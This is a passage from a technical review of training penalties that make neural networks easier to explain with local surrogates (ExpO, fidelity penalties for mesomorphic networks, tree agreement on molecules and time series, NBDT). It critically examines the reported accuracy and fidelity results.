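The faster version, ExpO-1D, varies only one random feature at a time, so the computation it needs is proportional to $m$, whatever the number of features. On the largest dataset, each training step took half as long as with the full version.

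The drawback of this saving is that ExpO-1D cannot detect interactions between features. The function $x_1x_2$ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so ExpO-1D does not penalize it. The full version varies both features at once, so it would penalize the function. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each feature, the best linear approximation to $x_1x_2$ would have a mean squared error of about 0.06.

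### Neighbourhood fidelity and stability

Plumb and colleagues measure the result on test cases with *neighbourhood fidelity*, the expected squared gap between the predictor $f$ and a surrogate $g$ over the neighbourhood $N_x$ of an input:

$$F(f,g,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(g(x')-f(x'))^2\big]$$

Lower values are better. The penalty uses its own quick least-squares fit, but the surrogates in the tests come from two existing explanation programs, LIME and MAPLE. LIME fits a linear function to the network's outputs on random variations of an input. MAPLE also fits a linear function, but it uses an ensemble of trees to learn from the data which cases count as neighbours.

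A second measure, *stability*, is the amount by which the explanation changes between nearby inputs. If $e(x,f)$ is the list of coefficients that the program gives for $x$, then

$$S(f,e,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[\lVert e(x,f)-e(x',f)\rVert^2\big]$$

Lower values are again better. If the coefficients are (3, 1) at one input and (2, 1) at a neighbour, that pair contributes 1 to the average.

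Plumb and colleagues used wider neighbourhoods in training than in testing. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of one, then used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the penalty and 0.1 for the tests. They tried several widths on the housing data, and 0.5 generally gave the best fidelity even though it is very large. Since the noise is independent for each feature, some sampled points may combine values that no real case has.

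### Test errors with and without the penalty

The experiments used eight datasets. Seven have numerical outcomes. The tables list these as six datasets from the UCI repository plus MSD, a large collection of songs, but the main text says seven from UCI plus MSD. The eighth dataset records whether each of 9,104 patients died in hospital.

For each dataset, the researchers first used validation data to choose the best of 25 combinations of depth and width for a network trained without the penalty. They kept that design and tried six penalty strengths. At the largest strength, the penalty had a tenth of the prediction loss's weight at the start of training. They selected the strength with the lowest validation loss, so the table shows the penalty at its most accurate setting. Each figure is the mean squared error on test data, averaged over 20 trials. Always guessing the average would give an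 error of about 1.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | No penalty | ExpO | ExpO-1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 392 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Communities | 1,993 | 102 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Day | 731 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.0058 |
| Housing | 506 | 11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Music | 1,059 | 69 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| MSD (release year of songs) | 515,345 | 90 | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.548 |

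Plumb and colleagues conclude that ExpO lowers the error on the communities, day and MSD datasets and achieves similar accuracy on the rest. The largest reduction, 500-fold on day, has little practical value. The true relationship in that dataset is almost exactly linear, so the unregularised network's error was already only 0.001. A penalty for departing from linear functions suits such data well, but a standalone linear regression would also fit it well.

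The evidence for the other gains is weaker. Bold type in the published results marks significant differences, and among the prediction errors it appears to mark only the full version's gain on MSD. But the fall in error on the day dataset is far too large to be chance, so it should be bold too. The caption also gives standard errors of 0.018 and 0.016 for the two MSD results. If those were really standard errors, the gain of 0.026 would be about as large as its own uncertainty and would not be significant.

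The figures make more sense as standard deviations across the 20 trials. If so, the gain on MSD is almost five times its standard error. The gain on communities is 2.3 times its standard error, which is borderline given how coarsely the averages are rounded. The differences on music, car fuel economy, housing and red wine could all be chance.

The same calculation gives clear evidence that ExpO-1D increased error on the communities dataset, by 0.06, or about four times the standard error. Plumb and colleagues report that ExpO-1D, which needs less computation, has no significant effect on accuracy on average. That is compatible with a 12% increase in error on one dataset and a 6% decrease on MSD.

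The clearest useful gain came from MSD, a dataset of half a million songs, even though learning theory suggests that restrictions help most when data are scarce. This gain was easier to detect because results varied less between trials, but at 4% it was proportionally no larger than the gains on communities or music. Overfitting was also still possible with this much data, because the largest network in the search has about a million weights, twice the number of songs.

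On the hospital data, accuracy over ten trials was 83.0% without a penalty, 83.4% with ExpO and 82.0% with ExpO-1D, which needs less computation. Plumb and colleagues interpret this as no effect from ExpO and a slight loss from ExpO-1D. In a 2019 workshop paper, they had claimed slightly better predictions across nine datasets, including this one and the MNIST handwritten digits. In the later paper, they report 99% accuracy on MNIST both with and without a penalty. The MNIST experiment used a different penalty, which discourages any change in the output near an input and so amounts to a constant surrogate.

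### How much more faithful the explanations became

The gains in fidelity were much larger than the changes in accuracy. The table gives neighbourhood fidelity for LIME's surrogates.

| Dataset | No penalty | ExpO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.041 | 0.011 | 73% |
| Communities | 0.110 | 0.079 | 28% |
| Day | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 97% |
| Housing | 0.140 | 0.057 | 59% |
| Music | 0.112 | 0.066 | 41% |
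| Red wine | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 92% |
| MSD | 0.117 | 0.029 | 75% |

Plumb and colleagues report that the smallest improvements were around 25%, but a few were slightly smaller. With MAPLE, neighbourhood fidelity improved by 23% on the communities data and 22% on the music data. Stability generally improved too, and on the hospital data both versions improved every measure.

Explanations from MAPLE improved even though MAPLE defines neighbourhoods differently from the penalty, so the penalty's benefit is not limited to one explanation program. Two of the conference's reviewers still found it unsurprising that training on a measure improves that measure. A later section covers a study with people, which gives a more independent test.

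An average can also hide large differences between inputs. For one randomly chosen house, ExpO-1D reduced LIME's neighbourhood fidelity from 1.15 to 0.02. Among five other houses, the full version reduced it from 0.057 to 0.00076 for one, from 0.076 to 0.058 for another, and left it at 0.0033 for a third.

Fidelity and accuracy did not always improve together, even when the analyst chose λ for accuracy. On the communities dataset, ExpO-1D improved MAPLE's neighbourhood fidelity from 0.31 to 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the full version, but made the predictions less accurate.

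### L1 and L2 penalties give similar accuracy

In an appendix, Plumb and colleagues describe training networks with L1 and L2 penalties on the six UCI datasets to see whether ordinary regularisation also makes networks easier to explain. The test errors help show whether the accuracy gains are specific to ExpO.

| Dataset | No penalty | ExpO | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
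| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Day | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.000017 | 0.00012 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On the communities and music datasets, L1 and L2 achieved most or all of ExpO's improvement, and L1 had the lowest error on car fuel economy. Excluding the day dataset, where all the errors are tiny, the average error was 0.428 without a penalty, 0.410 with ExpO, 0.416 with L1 and 0.420 with L2. These differences are too small to rank the three penalties. The most likely explanation is that the unregularised networks were somewhat overfitted and most reasonable penalties would have helped.

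Plumb and colleagues did not report L1 or L2 results for MSD, the dataset with the best evidence of a useful gain, so it is unknown whether an ordinary penalty would have matched ExpO there.

The penalties differed much more in their effect on explanations. L1 and L2 left LIME's neighbourhood fidelity almost unchanged on most datasets, and L2 worsened it on red wine from 0.033 to 0.047. On the day dataset, both improved it at least sixfold, probably because they brought the network closer to the true linear relationship in the data. ExpO's accuracy is similar to that of L1 and L2, so accuracy alone gives little reason to choose it, but its local explanations are much more faithful.

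### What happens as the penalty grows

These comparisons all use penalty strengths chosen for accuracy. For the housing data, Plumb and colleagues also plot neighbourhood fidelity against prediction error at several strengths. They present the curve as a way to choose a balance between accuracy and interpretability, so they do not expect accuracy and fidelity to keep rising together. In the main housing results, the penalised network's fidelity improved by 59%, while its error rose by 0.01, which is within the variation between trials.

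A very strong ExpO penalty should eventually turn the network into a single linear function, because the neighbourhoods overlap. If training works well, the most accuracy ExpO can lose is therefore roughly the gap between an unregularised network and a linear regression. That gap could still be large on data with strong interactions or sharp thresholds. Tree regularisation can instead push a network towards the same prediction for every input.

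An experiment on breast cancer data shows how a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. Plumb and colleagues compared ExpO with a *self-explaining neural network*, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018. This kind of network calculates coefficients for each input and uses them to make its prediction, so the coefficients serve as the explanation. Training also encourages the coefficients to change little between nearby inputs.

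With λ chosen for accuracy, the ExpO network made far fewer mistakes than the self-explaining one, but its explanations were less faithful. MAPLE's neighbourhood fidelity, where lower is better, was 0.039 for ExpO and 0.014 for the self-explaining network. The researchers then increased λ until the ExpO network's accuracy fell substantially, to about that of the self-explaining one. This improved its neighbourhood fidelity 28-fold, to 0.0014.

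They consider the 0.039 acceptable, but they misread it as an error of about 4% in the predicted probability. Neighbourhood fidelity is a squared error, so the typical gap is the square root of 0.039, or about 0.20. If the model predicts a 50% risk for a patient, the surrogate could easily give 30% or 70%.

One reviewer argued that nobody should apply LIME or MAPLE to a self-explaining network, since it already has an explanation. When the researchers used the network's own coefficients, its neighbourhood fidelity was 0.000031, over a hundred times better than LIME achieved on the strongly penalised ExpO network, but its stability was almost a hundred times worse. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that ExpO gives better explanations at equal accuracy. It also includes no unregularised network, so it can't show whether the weaker ExpO penalty reduced accuracy.

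### Comparison with a standalone linear model

If the penalty makes a network nearly linear everywhere, an analyst could use a linear model instead. The wine data suggest that a network can become nearly linear even at the penalty strength chosen for accuracy. Plumb and colleagues print LIME's coefficients for five wines. For the penalised network, the alcohol coefficient was 0.30 for all five, and the sulphate coefficient was between 0.16 and 0.18. For the unregularised network, the sulphate coefficient ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. Five wines are a small sample, but one linear function would describe the penalised network well for all of them. Plumb and colleagues do not report the error of a linear regression on these data.

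Another group did test ExpO on a linear model. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), which is about models whose individual predictions depend on few features, applies both versions of ExpO to neural networks and logistic regression. The table shows test AUC with the full version, along with the networks' training times.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Training time, ExpO | Training time, ExpO-1D |
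|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1,580 s | 686 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 125 s | 128 s |
| Diabetes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4,372 s | 2,032 s |
| FICO (credit risk) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 210 s | 195 s |

With this penalty, the neural network was no more accurate than logistic regression on any of the four datasets. ExpO-1D more than halved the training time on the two slowest datasets but made little difference on the other two.

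In the same paper, ExpO may have reduced accuracy on the diabetes data. Neural networks trained with ExpO reached an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.64 and 0.67 for networks trained with two other penalties, which reduce the number of features needed to explain a prediction. On COMPAS and FICO, all three penalties gave the same AUC. Measuring any loss from ExpO would require a comparison with networks trained without a penalty.

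### A fidelity penalty for self-explaining networks

More recently, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, added a fidelity penalty to a type of self-explaining network. In a mesomorphic network, a flexible network calculates a constant $w_0(x)$ and one coefficient per feature for each input, and the prediction is

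$$f(x)=w_0(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j(x)\,x_j$$

This looks like a linear model, but the coefficients can be misleading. Suppose the true function is $x_1+3x_2$ and an input has $x_1=2$ and $x_2=4$, so the correct answer is 14. Coefficients of 7 and 0 also give 14, but they make the second feature appear to have no effect. The L1 penalty in the original design makes this worse by pushing the network toward few nonzero coefficients.

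Hammer and colleagues take the coefficients calculated at one input, apply them to nearby points, and penalise the squared difference between the results and the network's outputs there. In the example, moving $x_2$ from 4 to 5 raises the correct answer to 17, but the coefficients 7 and 0 would still give 14. Unlike ExpO, this method needs no least-squares fit. Its nearby points lie on lines between real cases with the same or a similar outcome, so they may be more realistic than points made with random noise.

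A synthetic experiment illustrates when such a penalty improves accuracy. The outcome was $1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ plus noise, which kept any model's expected squared error from falling below 0.01. When a simple network calculated the coefficients, the error was 0.0115 without the penalty and 0.0118 with it. With a much more flexible network, the penalty reduced the error from 0.0444 to 0.0244. The penalty offset some of the harm from the network's unnecessary flexibility, but the simple network without the penalty was still more accurate. Each result comes from a single training run.

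On seven public classification datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.818:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Mesomorphic network | With fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| KC1 | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood Transfusion | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Australian | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
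| Fabert | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The penalty increased AUC on five datasets and reduced it on two. If it had no effect, at least five increases out of seven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Logistic regression averaged 0.820, slightly better than the penalised network, and CatBoost, a method that combines many trees, had the highest average at 0.829. Hammer and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. They focused on datasets where standard methods perform relatively poorly and left out the largest ones because they needed too much computation, so the results may not extend to large datasets where flexible models have a clear advantage.

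As they increased the penalty, fidelity quickly became almost perfect, while AUC generally rose at first and eventually fell. They chose the penalty strength by weighting validation AUC and a fidelity score equally. On Christine and Fabert, which have 1,636 and 800 features, this procedure selected a strength of 20, although a weaker penalty such as 0.5 gave noticeably better test results. Some of the 0.035 loss on Christine may therefore come from choosing the wrong strength.

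## Experiments with local surrogates for molecules and time series

Lee and colleagues build neighbourhoods from real examples, using chemically similar molecules or adjacent moments in a recording, because adding random noise to a molecule, unlike a row of a table, does not produce another molecule. In each of their three experiments, a soft penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but they report no repeated training runs or error bars. In the only experiment for which they report a range of penalty strengths, accuracy fell once agreement improved by more than a very small amount.

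### Predicting whether molecules are toxic

The Tox21 dataset has 7,831 molecules and twelve yes-or-no labels, each for a different toxic effect in a laboratory test. Between 3.5% and 16% of the results are positive, depending on the label. The predictor is a graph convolutional network, which represents each atom as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of the atoms bonded to it. The network has six layers of updates, each 1,800 numbers wide, and trains on about 6,300 molecules.

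The surrogate is a decision tree that splits on whether a molecule contains particular chemical substructures. Training holds the surrogates fixed while updating the network, so it needs no path-length estimator.

Two molecules are neighbours if their Tanimoto similarity, the number of substructures they share divided by the total number found in either, is above 0.6. Only about 60% of the molecules have a neighbourhood of more than two, and the median size of those neighbourhoods is 59. For the rest, even a one-split tree can match the network exactly, so their own neighbourhoods add nothing to the penalty.

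| Training method | AUC of network | AUC of surrogates | Agreement within neighbourhoods | Agreement across test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.922 |
| Symmetric penalty | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.967 |
| Hard limit | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.959 |

The AUC figures are averages over the twelve labels. The surrogates' AUC uses the prediction for each test molecule from its own local tree. Without the penalty, these trees had an AUC 0.003 higher than the network they were fitted to. A tree averages the network's outputs over similar molecules, which may cancel some of the network's errors. If so, we can get part of the benefit of agreement without changing how the network is trained.

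A standalone decision tree scored only 0.617, even after the researchers tuned its depth between 2 and 30. But a single tree is weak for this task, even among simple models. In *MoleculeNet* (2017), the benchmark collection that supplied the data, logistic regression on the same kind of substructure features scored 0.794. A network therefore improves on a simple model by closer to 0.03 than to 0.2, although a linear model with a coefficient for every substructure is also hard to interpret.

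### Two measures of agreement

Both agreement scores extend the AUC by using the network's outputs in place of the true labels. Each is the share of pairs of molecules that the surrogate ranks in the same order as the network. Lee and colleagues don't measure the gap between the surrogate's and the network's outputs because a network can shrink that gap without usefully changing its predictions. For example, moving every output halfway towards a common value would halve the gaps but leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged.

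The score within neighbourhoods compares the network's outputs for all the molecules around one test molecule with the outputs of that molecule's tree, then averages over the test set. A pair that the tree leaves tied counts as a failure, so even a good tree can score low. Suppose the network's outputs for four molecules are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a one-split tree predicts 0.8 for the first two and 0.15 for the others. The tree separates four of the six pairs and ties the other two, so it scores 0.67, the highest score any one-split tree could get here. The rise from 0.735 to 0.759 is therefore more informative than either number alone.

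Each molecule has its own tree, and the test-set score is the share of all pairs of molecules, however dissimilar, that the trees' outputs rank in the same order as the network does. The score is high even without a penalty, partly because the trees for very small neighbourhoods match the network exactly. Without the penalty, the trees tied or reversed the network's order for 7.8% of pairs, and the penalty reduced this to 3.3%.

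### Shallower trees

In the main experiment, each tree can be deeper when its neighbourhood is larger. A tree for 59 molecules can have five levels and up to 32 end groups, which would average fewer than two molecules each. This is not much of a simplification, so Lee and colleagues also trained and tested with one, two and three levels removed. The table shows agreement across the test set.

| Levels removed | Depth for 59 molecules | Most end groups | With penalty | No penalty |
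|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | 0.967 | 0.922 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.967 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.958 | 0.914 |

With the penalty, trees of at most four groups matched the network's ranking of molecules more closely than trees of 32 groups did without it. This is the best evidence in the toxicity experiment that the penalty makes the network simpler to describe. The researchers also report that the penalised network had a higher AUC than the unregularised one at all four depths, but they give the figure for only one depth.

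### Whether the gain in AUC could be chance

The symmetric penalty raised the AUC by 0.011. Two networks trained the same way can differ by this much if they start from different random weights. *MoleculeNet* trained each of its models three times on Tox21, and the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.006 for a graph convolutional network and 0.010 for another type of graph network. With spreads of that size, two runs would differ by 0.011 or more about 20% to 45% of the time even if the penalty did nothing.

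A more recent estimate of the variation between training runs is smaller. Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, trained a graph network five times on the original Tox21 competition data, and its AUC typically differed from the median by 0.003. With that much variation, a difference of 0.011 would be less likely to arise by chance, with a probability of roughly 8%.

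The results at four tree depths provide some repetition, but less than they seem to. All four penalised networks were apparently compared with the same unregularised network, since tree depth does not affect training without a penalty. If that network had an unlucky run, all four comparisons would favour the penalty. Even if all five networks were equally good, the unregularised one would come last 20% of the time by chance.

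Lee and colleagues also do not report the penalty strength for this experiment or how they chose it. They set aside 10% of the molecules for validation. The comparison is fair if they used those molecules to choose the penalty strength, but if they used test results, the gain is somewhat exaggerated.

The unregularised network may also have been a weak baseline. The graph convolutional network in *MoleculeNet* reached an AUC of 0.829 without any agreement penalty, slightly above the penalised network's 0.826. Even that network had a higher AUC on its training data, 0.905, and *MoleculeNet* describes overfitting as a general problem on these datasets. A network with six wide layers and few training molecules could easily overfit. If it did, other forms of regularisation might have helped as much as the agreement penalty, but the experiment did not test any.

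Results from different papers are only roughly comparable, though, because the papers may split the molecules differently. Ebner and colleagues found that the benchmark version of Tox21 has a different test set from the original competition and different proportions of toxic molecules. On the original test set, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.829, while the two graph networks they trained scored 0.811 and 0.815. A graph network may therefore not be the best predictor for this task, with or without a penalty.

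### Why the hard limit lost accuracy

The hard limit lowered the AUC by 0.071, far more than chance variation between runs could explain. Agreement within neighbourhoods was only 0.005 higher than with the symmetric penalty, and agreement across the test set was lower.

The likely reason is that the hard limit applies even where agreement is most difficult to achieve. Suppose the network disagrees with its tree by 0.02 in 98 neighbourhoods and by 0.50 in two others, where a small change in structure makes a molecule toxic in a way that a small tree cannot describe. The average disagreement is only about 0.03, so a soft penalty can leave both exceptions in place. A hard limit of 0.10 removes four-fifths of the disagreement in those two neighbourhoods and changes nothing in the other 98.

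Lee and colleagues found the pattern this explanation predicts. When they plotted disagreement for every training neighbourhood, a tiny fraction had high values under the symmetric penalty. The hard limit did not allow such values.

A few exceptions can change the AUC a lot because toxic molecules are rare. The test set has about 780 molecules, and for the rarest label fewer than 30 are toxic. Moving two of those from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC for that label by about 0.07.

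Some of the loss in accuracy may have come from training difficulties, because the hard limit requires the algorithm to adjust a separate multiplier for each neighbourhood along with the network's weights. The paper also reports the result for only one limit, and does not give its value. A looser limit would have reduced accuracy less, and a loose enough one would have had no effect. The experiment shows that this limit was too strict for these data, but not that every hard limit is worse than a soft penalty.

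### Forecasting the vibration of bearings

The second experiment used 200,736 short sequences cut from a NASA dataset of vibrations from four machine bearings. The network takes 80 time steps and forecasts the next 20, using each forecast as input for the one after it. It combines a convolutional layer, a recurrent layer and two ordinary layers.

The surrogate is a linear autoregressive model that predicts the next reading on each of four channels from the last two readings on all four. Each neighbourhood covers nine time steps on either side of a given moment, so the surrogates at the start and end of a 20-step forecast are fitted to sets with no points in common.

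The table gives the forecast error and the disagreement between the network and the surrogate, both as root mean squared differences in hundredths, where lower is better.

| λ | Error, asymmetric | Disagreement, asymmetric | Error, symmetric | Disagreement, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.136 | 4.197 | 8.136 | 4.197 |
| 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 | 8.089 | 4.169 |
| 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 | 8.315 | 3.426 |
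| 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 | 9.314 | 1.116 |
| 100 | 9.794 | 0.186 | 9.807 | 0.182 |
| Standalone linear model | 9.832 | 0 | 9.832 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, the asymmetric penalty reduced the error by 1%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to regularisation. Disagreement also fell, but by only 0.5%, so the surrogates described this network hardly any better than they described the unregularised one.

Larger gains in agreement reduced accuracy. At λ = 1, disagreement fell by 18% and error rose by 2%. At λ = 10, disagreement fell by 73% and error rose by 14%, which eliminated about two-thirds of the network's advantage over the standalone linear model. At λ = 100, almost none of that advantage was left, as expected when the neighbourhoods overlap.

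An analyst could still reasonably choose λ = 1 and accept a 2% higher error in exchange for surrogates that fit noticeably better. The surrogates' coefficients also changed 22% less from one time step to the next, so an explanation for one step was a better guide to the next.

The test set has about 20,000 sequences, so its size adds little uncertainty to a 1% difference. Variation between training runs could still explain the difference. Both versions of the penalty improved on the unregularised network at λ = 0.1, but both comparisons use the same single run of that network. The rise in error at λ = 10 and above is much too large and regular to be chance.

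With λ fixed at 1, Lee and colleagues also found that wider neighbourhoods increased the forecast error, because the network had to stay close to linear over a longer stretch. The surrogates changed more smoothly over time but matched the network less closely at the central point. They advise choosing the width according to which of these qualities matters more for the application.

The symmetric and asymmetric penalties gave nearly identical results at every strength. Training was faster with the asymmetric penalty, at 20.6 sequences per second compared with 14.6 for the symmetric one, but an equivalent form of the symmetric penalty reached 20.4.

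### Forecasting share prices

The 2018 workshop paper by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola included a dataset that the longer paper left out. The network used 30 days of prices for companies in the S&P 500 to forecast the next seven days of percentage changes. The penalty raised the forecast error very slightly, from 1.472 to 1.478; a linear model's error was 1.557. The penalty also reduced disagreement with the surrogates by 25%, from 0.571 to 0.427.

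The penalty strength was probably 1, because the bearing result in the same table matches the result for λ = 1. If so, a moderate penalty noticeably improved agreement with a small loss of accuracy, as it did for the bearings. The 0.4% loss is too small to distinguish from chance without repeated runs.

In the stock experiment, the surrogate predicted each price from four prices on each of seven days, which requires 29 coefficients including the constant. Each neighbourhood had only 13 points, so an ordinary linear fit could normally have matched the network exactly, making the penalty zero. The penalty stayed above zero only because the surrogate was fitted with ridge regression, so it discouraged functions that needed large coefficients rather than nonlinear functions.

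### Learning to represent molecules

In the last experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, without labels, on 1.5 million molecules from the ZINC database and tested it on 20,000 others. Its encoder compresses each molecule into a list of numbers with some uncertainty attached, and its decoder rebuilds the molecule from those numbers. They penalised the encoder when a local decision tree, using the same substructures and neighbourhoods as in the toxicity experiment, failed to reproduce the encoder's output.

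The measure of success is the evidence lower bound, a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a molecule. Higher values (here, closer to zero) are better.

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lower bound, encoder | −21.6 | −21.5 |
| Evidence lower bound, trees in place of encoder | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| Disagreement between trees and encoder | 4.64 | 3.98 |

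Disagreement fell by 14% with no visible loss in performance. The apparent gain of 0.1 is the smallest possible difference between figures rounded to one decimal place, so the true difference could be anywhere between almost zero and 0.2. The paper reports one result for each method and does not state the value of λ.

The trees remained a poor substitute for the encoder. Replacing the encoder with them lowered the bound by 3.8 without the penalty and by 3.6 with it. Most of the substructures the trees selected were in side chains, not in a molecule's central framework. This pattern makes chemical sense because similar molecules usually share that framework and differ in their side chains.

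### Later work on graphs and sequences

The experiments from 2018 and 2019 are still the most direct evidence about this penalty on molecules and time series, because later research has mostly taken other approaches. Two of the same researchers, Lee and Jaakkola (2019), soon tried building the simple model into the network. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, they designed networks that are exactly equivalent to decision trees whose splits test a weighted sum of features. These networks need no separate surrogate, and on molecular tasks they outperformed other methods of training such trees. But a network with $M$ units corresponds to a tree with up to $2^M$ leaves, so 20 units can give about a million, far too many for a person to read.

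Recent work on forecasting tends to fit surrogates after training, which cannot change the model's accuracy. *NVExplain* (2026) fits local linear functions to a finished model's forecasts. It varies the input series in ways that preserve continuity and seasonal patterns, which makes the neighbourhoods more realistic than adding independent noise to each time step would. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) trains a surrogate to copy a combination of forecasting models. It found that inherently more predictable series had both more accurate forecasts and more faithful surrogates. Accuracy and fidelity can therefore rise together across datasets without a penalty, so measuring a penalty's effect requires comparing models trained with and without it on the same data.

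The recent method most similar to the agreement penalty comes from *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025), which trains a flexible model together with a linear surrogate. Its experiments use tables of housing and census data, not graphs or sequences.

*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) uses a penalty that limits how much information passes between fragments of a molecule. The method does not involve a surrogate, but it raises a related problem, which is that a stronger penalty does not always improve the explanations. It improved them when the task was to detect phosphorus, but on some other tasks the explanations were best with no penalty (λ = 0).

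## Evidence from larger image and language models

Researchers have tested agreement penalties mostly on small networks. Two related image classification methods use larger ones, some with eleven million weights or more, and neither lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point in the reported results. In both methods, however, the simple model starts from features the network has computed, so it approximates much less of the network's computation than a tree that starts from the raw input. The closest work on language models simplifies the model and does not directly test an agreement penalty.

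### Turning a network's last layer into a tree

The early layers of an image classifier convert a picture into a list of features $x$. The last layer holds one list of weights $w_k$ for each class. The score for class $k$ is the inner product of $w_k$ and $x$, and the network picks the class with the highest score. *NBDT* ("neural-backed decision tree"; Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces this last step with a decision tree.

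An algorithm builds the tree from a network that has already been through ordinary training. It rescales every class's weight list to the same length, merges the two most similar classes into a group, and keeps merging until one group contains every class. Each group's weight list is the average of its classes' lists. The tree therefore reflects which classes the network treats as similar. A tree based on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, would be different. WordNet places birds nearer to cats than to planes, but photographs of birds and planes often share a background of sky.

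At each branching point, the tree converts the scores of the groups below that point into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along the path from the top of the tree to that class.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network gives a picture scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog, 2.2 for car and −2.0 for truck. The network picks car because it has the highest score. The tree uses the same four scores but first averages them within each group, which gives 1.5 for animals and 0.1 for vehicles. It gives animals a probability of 0.80, and cat a probability of 0.73 among animals, so cat gets 0.59 overall. Car gets only 0.19 because truck's low score lowers the vehicle average, so the tree picks cat.

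The *tree supervision loss* makes such conflicts less common. Training minimises

$$\beta_t\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{network's output},\,y)\;+\;\omega_t\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{tree's output},\,y)$$

where $y$ is the true class and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to that class. The weight $\omega_t$ starts at zero and grows during training, while $\beta_t$ shrinks. If the picture really shows a car, the ordinary loss pushes the score for truck down slightly. The tree supervision loss pushes it up, because that raises the average for vehicles. Over many pictures, related classes come to have similar scores.

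Both terms in the training loss compare an output with the true label, and neither compares the tree with the network, so this is not quite an agreement penalty. The tree and the network become more alike only because they share all their weights and are trained to predict the same labels. Unlike an agreement penalty, the tree supervision loss also penalises a constant output.

### Which of the three models improved

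Wan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. The middle column gives the accuracy of the network's ordinary last layer after training with the tree supervision loss.

| Dataset | Network type | Original network | Network after tree loss | Tree |
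|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 94.97 | 94.84–94.97 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR10 | WideResNet | 97.62 | – | 97.55 |
| CIFAR100 | ResNet18 | 75.92 | 76.96 | 77.09 |
| CIFAR100 | WideResNet | 82.09 | 82.87 | 82.97 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 64.13 | 66.55 | 64.23 |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65 | 68.51 | 67.72 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 60.76 | – | 61.26 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23 | – | 76.60 |

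The network's accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet but did not improve on CIFAR10. The tree was clearly more accurate than the original network only on CIFAR100. On TinyImageNet it was about as accurate as the original, though an appendix lists 63.77 for the ResNet18 tree, which would be a small loss. On ImageNet, the tree gained half a point with one network and lost slightly more than that with the other.

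The gains were smaller for stronger networks. On CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, the WideResNet gained less accuracy than the ResNet18, and on ImageNet the weaker network's tree gained accuracy while the stronger network's tree lost some. We would expect this if the extra loss term works as a regulariser, since a network that already predicts well has less error to remove. It also gives some reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to the best image models.

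On TinyImageNet, the ResNet18 was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than its own tree, so the two must give different answers for at least 2.3% of the images. Wan and colleagues report the accuracy of each but not how often they agree.

Some of these gains could be due to chance. CIFAR100 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the paper gives no error bars. But the network improved in all four comparisons on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, which would happen only about 6% of the time if the loss had no effect.

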